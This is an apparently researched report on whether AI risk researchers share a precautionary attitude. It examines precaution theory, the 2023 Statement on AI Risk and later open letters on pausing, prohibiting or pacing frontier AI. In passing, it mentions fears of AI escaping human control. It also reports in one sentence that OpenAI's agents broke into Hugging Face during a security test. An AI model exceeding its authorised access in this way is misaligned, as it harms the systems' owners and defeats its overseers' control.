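# Do AI Risk Researchers Share a Precautionary Attitude? The Evidence

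## What a shared precautionary attitude would be, and how it could be recognized

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned publicly that advanced systems could do severe and permanent harm, up to human extinction. Such warnings suggest a precautionary attitude, meaning a willingness to make sacrifices now to avoid a grave or irreversible harm whose probability is uncertain. Survey evidence is more mixed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of machine learning researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one.

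At least two interpretations fit these numbers. Researchers may share a commitment to caution but disagree about whether slowing down would make anyone safer. Or they may have no common principle and agree only on a request that requires very little of most of them. To distinguish these, we need a fairly exact definition of precaution and a way to recognize it in the statements people sign, the answers they give, and what they do.

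### Weak and strong precaution

The vocabulary of precaution comes mostly from environmental and health regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives "better safe than sorry" as the usual summary, and traces part of the idea's appeal to past failures. Regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as those from asbestos, because nobody had proved the causal link, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

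Governments adopted a weak version of the idea in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This version is weak because it rules out one reason for inaction but doesn't specify what anyone should do or how much they should spend.

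The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a stronger version, drawn up at the 1998 Wingspread Conference by some 35 North Americans and Europeans with backgrounds in science, law, policy and environmental work. Under this version, people should take precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The two versions would place very different demands on an AI developer. Under a Rio-style rule, the developer could not dismiss a danger merely because it was unproven, whereas a Wingspread-style rule would require the developer to make the case for safety before going ahead. Two researchers who both profess "precaution" can therefore mean different things by it.

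In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pressed a standard objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Suppose a rule demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulating and not regulating both carry some risk of that kind, so the rule forbids both and paralyzes anyone who tries to follow it. For example, slowing AI development might delay medical treatments or give less careful developers the lead, so a rule that reacts to any possible harm would prohibit the slowdown as well as the development.

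According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replied that Sunstein's argument assumes both that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. The first assumption is false of most formulations, which reserve precaution for severe dangers. Randall's side can answer the second with case studies of past regulation in which the two risks were far from equal. This second reply is harder to apply to AI, because much of the debate among researchers is about how the risks of slowing compare with the risks of proceeding.

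Weak versions attract the opposite complaint. Sunstein holds that they are trivial, since everyone already accepts that a lack of absolute proof does not excuse inaction. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes a similar point about a principle that merely permits precaution, which a person could follow forever without taking any precautions. Daniel Steel disagrees. He treats the weak principle as a constraint on how people make decisions, because it rules out any method that would leave them idle for lack of certainty. For example, cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so the weak principle counts against relying on it when nobody has them. This constraint is real but modest, since a researcher could honour it and still oppose every proposal to slow AI development.

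### Catastrophe and irreversibility

Between a rule that forbids everything and a rule that demands nothing, several writers have looked for a principle that applies only to the worst harms. Stephen Gardiner's proposal starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin gives odd results. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

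- Knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or at best extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are in some adequate sense realistic.

Gardiner argues that the dispute over climate precautions is about whether these conditions hold, not about the principle itself. The same could be true of AI. A researcher who expects AI to end most disease cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Another may not consider extinction scenarios realistic. Both could fully accept Gardiner's principle and still vote against a pause, so opposition to a pause alone does not show that a researcher lacks a precautionary attitude.

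Sunstein criticizes strong precaution but has defended two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For catastrophic harms, he recommends special precautions against the worst case, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of such losses. Human extinction would fall under both principles.

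The word "irreversible" is ambiguous, however, and Sunstein (2010) tried to clarify it in *Irreversibility*. In a sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. People who call only some losses irreversible may mean that an action closes off future choices, which makes it worth giving something up to stay flexible. They may also mean that the thing lost is unique and nothing could replace it. Someone with the first meaning in mind can weigh caution against what it would sacrifice, and will sometimes decide against it. That trade-off is much harder to accept under the second meaning. In this report, an irreversible outcome is a loss that nobody can later undo, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and researchers who use the term may have either meaning in mind.

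### The option value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), worked out the flexibility argument for decisions about natural environments, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible action. This value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

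An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. A company can develop a wild valley now or wait one period and decide then. Development is irreversible and yields 10 in each period. Left wild, the valley is worth 8 in the first period. In the second, it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, so 8 on average.

| Choice now | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
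| Develop | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait, and learn the valley's worth before deciding | 8 | 13 | 21 |

A company that waits and learns nothing will develop in the second period, because developing is worth 10 and preserving is worth 8 on average, and it will have lost 2 by the delay. A company that learns the valley's worth will develop if that worth is 0 and preserve if it is 16, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 16 = 13. Learning adds 3, which is the quasi-option value, and the delay loses only 2, so waiting is better. The calculation uses plain averages, so it does not depend on the company being risk-averse.

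Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If the wild valley is worth 6 in the first period, waiting loses 4, so developing immediately yields 20 and waiting yields 19. If the company could restore the valley for free, it would develop immediately, choose again in the second period and collect 23.

For AI, this means that a pause (a temporary halt to training or deploying the most capable systems) has option value only to the extent that people learn something useful during it, such as how to keep such systems under control. Two researchers can agree that loss of control would be permanent and still disagree about a pause, because one expects researchers to learn a lot in a year and the other expects them to learn little without newer systems to study. The OECD points out that a policy can also cause irreversible harm. For example, patients could die waiting for a treatment that faster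 progress would have brought.

### Why shared principles would matter

Whether the people who warn about AI share a principle affects how much weight governments should give to their collective voice. The standard framing of this issue comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) observed that policymakers who face technical uncertainty turn to networks of experts, who then help define what states take their interests to be. He called such a network an epistemic community if its members shared normative and principled beliefs that give a value-based rationale for what they do, beliefs about causes, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy enterprise.

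Common training would not be enough. Haas deliberately set a stricter standard than a shared faith in the scientific method, reasoning that people who share that faith can still interpret ambiguous data quite differently. Machine learning researchers who use the same techniques and read the same papers could fail to meet his standard because they disagree about principles, causes, or both.

It is less clear how much unity the concept requires. In the same issue, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American epistemic community with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, but described that community as an aggregation of factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals. So a divided group can still have influence. Later scholarship does not seem to have settled how much agreement is needed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking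 Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not evolved much since 1992 and that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. It therefore seems more useful to ask how much AI risk researchers agree than whether they qualify as an epistemic community.

### Five levels of commitment

Precaution comes in degrees, and a person's willingness to bear costs is the natural measure. Proposals about AI fall roughly into five levels, in order of rising cost:

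1. Concern about the risk.
2. More safety research.
3. Readiness to pause if a stated condition is met.
4. Slowing now.
5. Prohibition until safety is shown.

Expressing concern takes only a signature or a tick in a box. More safety research costs money, but usually not the money of those who call for it, and safety researchers may well benefit from it. Their support for it is therefore weaker evidence of a precautionary attitude than support from researchers who might lose funding to it. A conditional pause restricts nobody until somebody decides that its trigger has been met, so its seriousness depends on how precisely the trigger is defined. Slowing development now immediately sets back companies, researchers and anyone waiting for the benefits. Prohibition until safety is shown puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread text does.

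The levels are ordered by how much they demand, but a person can accept a higher level without accepting every level below it. Someone who thinks technical safety research is hopeless, for example, could favour prohibition and see no point in funding more of that research. For most people, though, support can be expected to fall at the higher levels. The 2023 survey has a figure near each end of the range, 70% at the second level and 35% at the fourth, but the 35% measures a preference about pace rather than support for a policy.

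### Three kinds of agreement, and three tests

The members of a group can agree with a statement in different ways. In a substantive consensus, they accept the same conclusion because of the same principle, and broadly agree about when that principle applies.

An incompletely theorized agreement is looser. Sunstein coined the term in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) for legal disputes in which people agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, but disagree about fundamental principle. For example, some people support independent courts as a guard against tyranny, others because they think such courts make government more democratic or more efficient. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) discusses Sunstein's idea alongside a related one, Rawls's "overlapping consensus". Rawls thought that Catholics and secular humanists could both affirm his account of justice, each from within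 their own tradition. Similarly, two AI researchers might halt training at the same trigger, one from fear of extinction and the other from fear of what a government might do with the technology. A policymaker could rely on both of them even though they do not share a philosophy.

A lowest common denominator is much less useful to a policymaker. People can all accept it because it leaves out whatever divides them, which may include every question about what to do. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that proposes no policy. It could have come from any of the three kinds of agreement, and the signatures alone are not enough to tell which.

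Other kinds of evidence can help if they bear on whether people still support a request when it becomes specific or requires sacrifice, and on what happens when they have to give their reasons.

| Kind of agreement | Specific request | Costly request | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive consensus | Support holds | Support holds | Largely the same |
| Incompletely theorized agreement on a practice | Support holds | Support mostly holds | Different, but they favour the same action |
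| Lowest common denominator | Support splits | Support falls away | Different, and they favour different actions |

The middle row needs a qualification. Sunstein (2000), in *Constitutional Agreements Without Constitutional Theories*, extended his term to agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech. People who agree on such a formulation often disagree about particular cases, much as they would with a lowest common denominator. The two kinds of agreement arguably differ in whether the parties keep treating the formulation as binding and argue from it in hard cases.

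The tests can also mislead. A researcher who rejects a specific pause may object to its length or its enforcement. One who refuses a burdensome measure may believe that rivals would carry on regardless. Both may still hold the precautionary attitude even though their support has dropped, and only their reasons can show whether they do. Reasons are the scarcest kind of evidence, and people can invent them after the fact, so it is useful to check what researchers tell an interviewer against what they do when caution requires a real sacrifice.

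### Three populations

"AI researchers" in news reports and policy debates can mean any of three groups, and people often quote evidence about one group as evidence about another. An AI risk researcher is anyone whose work or public statements address severe harm from advanced AI, which includes some members of all three groups.

AI safety researchers are people whose main work is reducing risks from AI systems, through technical research or governance. Surveys of these researchers often cover matters internal to the field. *Expert Survey* (2025), for instance, collected researchers' ratings of the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Such ratings help funders choose among projects at the second level of commitment, but they do not directly show whether the raters would accept a slowdown.

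Machine learning authors are a much larger group, defined by publication regardless of their interest in risk. Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from six leading venues and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Many respondents work on problems far from safety. The 70% who wanted more safety research therefore mostly work outside that field, which makes their answer more informative about caution than the same answer from safety researchers would be.

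Signatories of public statements select themselves by agreeing with a text that somebody else wrote. Nobody knows how many people read the text and declined to sign, or why, so even a very long list of signatures cannot show what share of a profession agrees. One person can belong to all three groups. For example, a professor might publish at a leading venue, run a safety laboratory and sign an open letter.

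## The 2023 Statement on AI Risk and its signatories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" dangers to society as a whole, with pandemics and nuclear war as the two examples. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of academics, engineers and public figures. Its exact content matters because it is an obvious source to cite for the claim that AI experts agree about the danger.

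### Reading the sentence

Mitigating a risk means making it smaller. Someone who would be satisfied with a cut from 10% to 9% can sign the statement, and so can someone who wants no advanced system built until the risk is zero. People who build such systems can also sign if they believe their own safety work reduces the risk.

The phrase "the risk of extinction" implies that a risk exists, but one signatory could put the probability at one in two and another at one in ten thousand. Even the lower figure would be serious, because with about eight billion people alive it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

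The statement's phrase "from AI" could refer to systems that escape human control or to people who use AI to make a pathogen, for example. In a reply, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called the phrase ambiguous, but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent. They objected that people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously could do the same harm much sooner.

A "global priority" could mean the world's most urgent problem or one of many on a long list. Lazar and colleagues used the stronger reading, a problem among the most important and most urgent. The statement also doesn't specify who should act, so company heads and government officials can each sign it believing that the other group is responsible.

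"Alongside" is the vaguest word in the statement. It could mean that AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, or that it deserves equal effort. The organizers favoured the second reading. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the release the center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing nuclear risks. But equal effort is compatible with many policies. Several governments regard nuclear war as one of the gravest dangers, yet they keep nuclear arsenals and rely on deterrence and treaties to manage the danger. Similarly, a person could rank AI with nuclear war and still expect companies to keep developing it.

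The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, and doesn't mention slowing down. A signature therefore shows the first of the five levels of commitment, concern about the risk. Most signatories presumably also accept the second level, since making something a priority normally means spending time or money on it, although the text doesn't mention research. Nothing in it reaches the third level, a conditional pause. In one respect, signatories commit themselves to less than the governments that adopted the Rio Declaration, which rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

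Signing the statement does not necessarily show a special concern about irreversible losses. Extinction is the clearest case of such a loss, but the statement compares AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Humanity has survived every pandemic so far, and could probably survive some nuclear wars. A person might sign because all three dangers are very large.

### Why it was so short

The center said the statement was meant to open up discussion of the most severe risks, which it thought people found difficult to raise, and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Many researchers could worry privately about extinction while each assumed that few colleagues did. A public list of names would correct that impression even if it changed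 nobody's mind about AI.

On the day the statement was published, Hendrycks told the New York Times that he saw it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He believed that even people in AI wrongly thought there were only a handful of "doomers". The statement was deliberately short because Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them, and he thought that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

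The organizers had a recent example of how a more specific request could deter signatories. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause, and few people at the leading laboratories had signed it.

In its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety argued that reducing the risk requires both research and regulation, quickly and in tandem, because neither is sufficient alone. The statement it asked others to sign doesn't mention research or regulation.

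The organizers designed the statement to be a lowest common denominator, as described in the previous section. To find out whether the signatories shared anything more, we have to look at who they were and what else they wrote.

### Who signed

The statement first went to a few prominent AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Roose reported that it then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed it. The center confirmed signatories' identities by email or personal contact. According to Roose, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed by launch.

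That description seems to fit only part of the list. As the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) stood on 31 May, the day after publication, it also had many names from outside the field. The signatories fall into roughly four types:

- Academics who work on AI include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
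- Company heads include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The chief executives of the smaller firms Inflection AI and Stability AI also signed.
- Laboratory staff include the leaders of teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. They also include people who make the systems more capable, such as the head of Anthropic's pretraining team.
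- People outside AI include a former president of Estonia, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the musician Grimes.

The list of signatories grew after the launch. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu near the top, where the early version does not. It also includes Emanuel Adler, who wrote the 1992 study of arms control experts. The page gives no running total, so the launch figure is still the one to quote, as a minimum.

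The site sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the first label is a poor measure of expert opinion. The 2024 sign-up form let people identify themselves as AI scientists by ticking a box. A software engineer at Google DeepMind is listed as an AI scientist, while several researchers who lead work on AI governance at the laboratories are listed with Altman among the notable figures.

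The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement, reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Meta's leaders did not sign, and TIME noted that Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, had previously dismissed warnings of existential risk. However, the 2024 copy includes one research scientist at Meta AI.

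### What some signatories believed

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement. Two days after its publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and overlooked the word "extinction". He took the statement to mean that society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He thought the risk was worth taking seriously without panic. The press coverage surprised him, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

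David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, signed the same sentence but meant something very different by it. Episode notes from the podcast For Humanity credit him with a role in the statement. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger believes that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course. Krueger's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), written nearly three years after the statement, almost repeats the statement's opening words but replaces "global" with "overriding".

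The replacement makes the commitment much stronger, because a global priority can be weighed against other goods, whereas an overriding one comes before them. Krueger's reason is that efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This resembles Sunstein's second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something irreplaceable. Schneier's comparison of budgets doesn't involve that kind of loss.

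Krueger's position may have hardened after 2023, so the later essay is not a reliable guide to what he thought when he signed. But part of that position is older. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his time at Cambridge, he already described the arrival of advanced AI as an unprecedented challenge of global coordination, and he expected technical research to be important but probably not decisive. A researcher with that view would consider more funding for safety work an inadequate response, even though funding that work is the most natural practical reading of the statement.

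Hendrycks falls somewhere between them. He told Australia's ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that AI poses "serious risks of human extinction" and that the public deserves to know the stakes. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he recommended guardrails and new institutions before the danger arrives, and cited pandemics as a risk the public had not been thinking about before COVID-19. This is a precautionary argument, but he did not give a probability for the risk or call for a halt in either statement.

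The Center for AI Safety's newsletter quoted Hinton as saying he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories still thought runaway AI was far off and would need a scientific advance nobody could yet anticipate. Schneier agreed. If they were right, Hinton was more worried about the near future than most other signatories.

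Altman supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models, and with two colleagues he proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Roose reported both ideas in his article on the statement, but signatories did not have to accept either.

These few people don't show how opinion was distributed among the several hundred signatories, but they do show how widely signatories could disagree. One did not expect extinction at all, while another came to think it more likely than not. One wanted the risk to have the same priority as pandemic preparedness, while another now wants preventing extinction to come before everything else. Their reasons differ and favour different amounts of caution, which fits a lowest common denominator better than the other two kinds of agreement. The evidence would be stronger if it covered more of the AI scientists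 on the list, since Schneier's expertise is in computer security.

### Marketing, distraction and vagueness

Some critics doubted that the signatories were sincere. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people in a quarrel who shout "hold me back!" and accused them of bluffing. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises the product's power. Lazar and colleagues also argued that the rules proposed by industry leaders would further entrench those leaders' power.

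The charge is somewhat plausible for executives, whose signatures did not oblige them to change anything and who may have gained from appearing responsible. It is much less plausible for the other signatories. Hinton had just quit his job at Google, and the philosophers and climate scientists have no AI models to sell. Even Rushkoff conceded to Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well.

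Lazar and colleagues also proposed a test of sincerity. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for such systems to be eliminated. But a signatory who expects the danger to come from much later systems can keep working on today's without contradiction. The test therefore applies only to signatories who think extinction could be near, and the statement doesn't show which ones do.

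A separate complaint, made by Baker, was that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and exploited labour. Some AI researchers made similar points. Lajoie and Sridhar argued against making extinction a global priority in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, although both belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also works. Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected the scientists who had signed but did not see how AI could cause extinction, and that he wanted a conversation about realistic risks.

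Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. TIME reported that he thought it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. In its newsletter, the center later supported a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a group concerned mainly with present harms, to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Liability would cover copyright infringement as well as chemical weapons. The two organizations could favour the same rule for different reasons, which would be an incompletely theorized agreement on a specific practice.

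Schneier's experience is the best evidence that the text was too vague. He signed what he took to be a modest claim about effort, and newspapers then reported that experts had warned of extinction. That was a fair reading, since the statement uses the word "extinction", but it means that a signatory's public position can end up stronger than his private one. Hendrycks defends the short text on the grounds that a longer one would have lost signatories and blurred the message. This may well be true, and the short text seems to have been a good choice for starting a discussion. Only a few months earlier, according to the newsletter, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. After the statement came out, the British prime minister responded that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. But the short text was a poor way to learn what experts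 want.

### What a list of names can establish

The list shows that several hundred identifiable people were willing to attach their names and employers to a statement containing the word "extinction". The subject sounded far-fetched enough in early 2023 that an academic who signed took at least a small reputational risk. The signatories include some of the most cited people in the field, so worry about extinction was not confined to outsiders.

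The list of signatories cannot show what share of the profession supports the statement, because it counts only people who signed. The response rate in the survey by Grace and colleagues implies that they approached about 18,500 machine learning authors. If all 350 launch signatories had been among those authors, they would have made up roughly 2%. That figure would not measure support, because nobody asked most of the others to sign. Inferring majority support from the signatories' fame would be just as wrong.

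How the statement circulated also affected who signed it. It spread through personal contacts and a few laboratories. The 31 May version has long runs of physicists, then philosophers, then psychologists. The Center for AI Safety may have sorted the names, or invitations may have gone out field by field. If invitations went out by field, a discipline's presence on the list depends partly on whom the organizers invited.

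Some people who did not sign never saw the text, and others may have had employers to consider or disliked group statements. LeCun rejected the statement's premise. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was missing from the list at launch. He had just testified to the US Senate in favour of more regulation, so his absence is hardly evidence of indifference to risk.

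The list also doesn't show which signatories had second thoughts. The Center for AI Safety's 2024 copy still includes Schneier, although he had publicly said that he did not believe in the risk the statement describes.

A signature is also a poor guide to whether someone holds a precautionary attitude. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan attacked the statement, but in the same essay they endorsed "applying the precautionary principle" and called for concrete steps against risks that have not yet materialized. They also wanted to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating "god-like" AI at all, a more radical question than any the signatories had to consider. Sorting researchers by signature would class Schneier as cautious and these three as incautious.

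## Statements and joint documents that ask for more

The 2023 Statement proposed no policy, so it could not show whether its signatories agreed on what to do. Other texts make requests, so they can help show whether support holds or splits as the requests become more specific.

Three of these texts are open letters, which people could only sign or refuse to sign as written. Researchers drafted the others together, so each author had some chance to remove anything they could not accept.

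### A six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4," then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This request belongs at the fourth level of commitment, slowing now, but it is narrow. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

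Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later, the institute claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. The earliest lists were unreliable because the letter leaked on social media before the launch and somebody maliciously added false names.

Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*. Stuart Russell signed it too, according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, which also mentioned engineers at DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's staff had consulted both men while writing the letter. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

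A pause has option value only if people use the time to learn something, but the institute mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on a safer way to proceed. It conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. A researcher could therefore take the danger seriously and still doubt that this particular pause would reduce it.

People supported even this fairly specific request for different reasons. The institute told those who thought human-level AI was hype that they could still worry about malicious users and misled consumers. When some signatories publicly hedged their support, it replied that full consensus on such difficult issues was not possible.

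### Prohibition until safety is shown

The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger request in October 2025. Signatories of its *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

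The statement belongs at the fifth level, prohibition until safety is shown. It doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus exists, or how broad it must be. The field is so divided that a strict reading would give a fairly small group of doubters something close to a veto.

More than 2,000 people had signed by the launch on 22 October 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. By 26 July 2026 the institute's site showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories, who included Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

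Such a broad group probably signed for different reasons. The institute's introduction to the statement lists economic obsolescence, loss of liberty, threats to national security and possible human extinction. A person could also support the second condition, a demand for democratic consent, without any special concern about irreversible harm.

A prohibition is the highest of the five levels, but how much a signatory gives up by supporting it depends on their job and on when they expect superintelligence. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is decades away gives up little by supporting a prohibition now, while the laboratories that plan to build it within ten years would have to abandon their main project. A laboratory head's signature would therefore be stronger evidence of a precautionary attitude than a professor's. A person can also consistently support the prohibition and oppose a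 six-month pause, because the prohibition would still let companies improve systems that fall short of superintelligence.

### Tools for slowing down

Laboratory staff signed in large numbers only when the request was weaker. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories see a real risk that it will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter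 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

This request falls between the second level and the third. It goes beyond safety research because the tools are meant to restrain development, but it states no condition for using them, so signing it commits nobody to pause at any particular point. It closely resembles the "option" that Sunstein recommends paying for when a harm is irreversible. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who signed as a vice president at Meta, likewise wrote in a comment beside her name that building the capacity now would give society "valuable optionality", and that deciding to use it would require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus.

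The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the signatory list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz gave a total of 1,224 the next day, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later saw 1,324. The named signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

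The signatories are a minority of the companies' employees. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers include salespeople and recruiters, and the list had been public for less than a day, so the percentages are weak evidence of what researchers think.

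Signing this letter was probably less risky than signing such letters usually is. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some presumably still thought signing could harm them.

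#### What "pace" means

The wording made it easy for people with different views to sign. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, praised it for asking for preparation instead of action, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and leaving out the full extent of the danger. He thought many signatories would not have signed if it had said "stop".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is much more pessimistic about advanced AI, criticized the same choices. The letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He still welcomed the letter as progress.

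Supporters also interpret "pace" in different ways. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes it to mean controlling when a jurisdiction gets AI above a specified capability level. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote in her comment that slowing down means redirecting more research and development towards safety, not reducing its pace. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the letter but wanted much more clarity about what the phrase meant.

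#### Why people signed

Seventy of the signatories on akrolsmir's copy (6%) left public comments. They are self-selected, but they give their reasons for signing, which most lists of names leave out.

Some signatories wanted a slowdown soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, and David Clyde, also of OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Others wanted to prepare in case a slowdown became necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet consider the pace dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down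 while its competitors advanced.

Mowshowitz also quotes Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who is "not in favor of stopping" but called this the first letter of its kind to seem "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government to do something laboratories could not do alone. McCoy's comments are a rare explanation of why a laboratory employee might refuse the earlier letters and sign this one.

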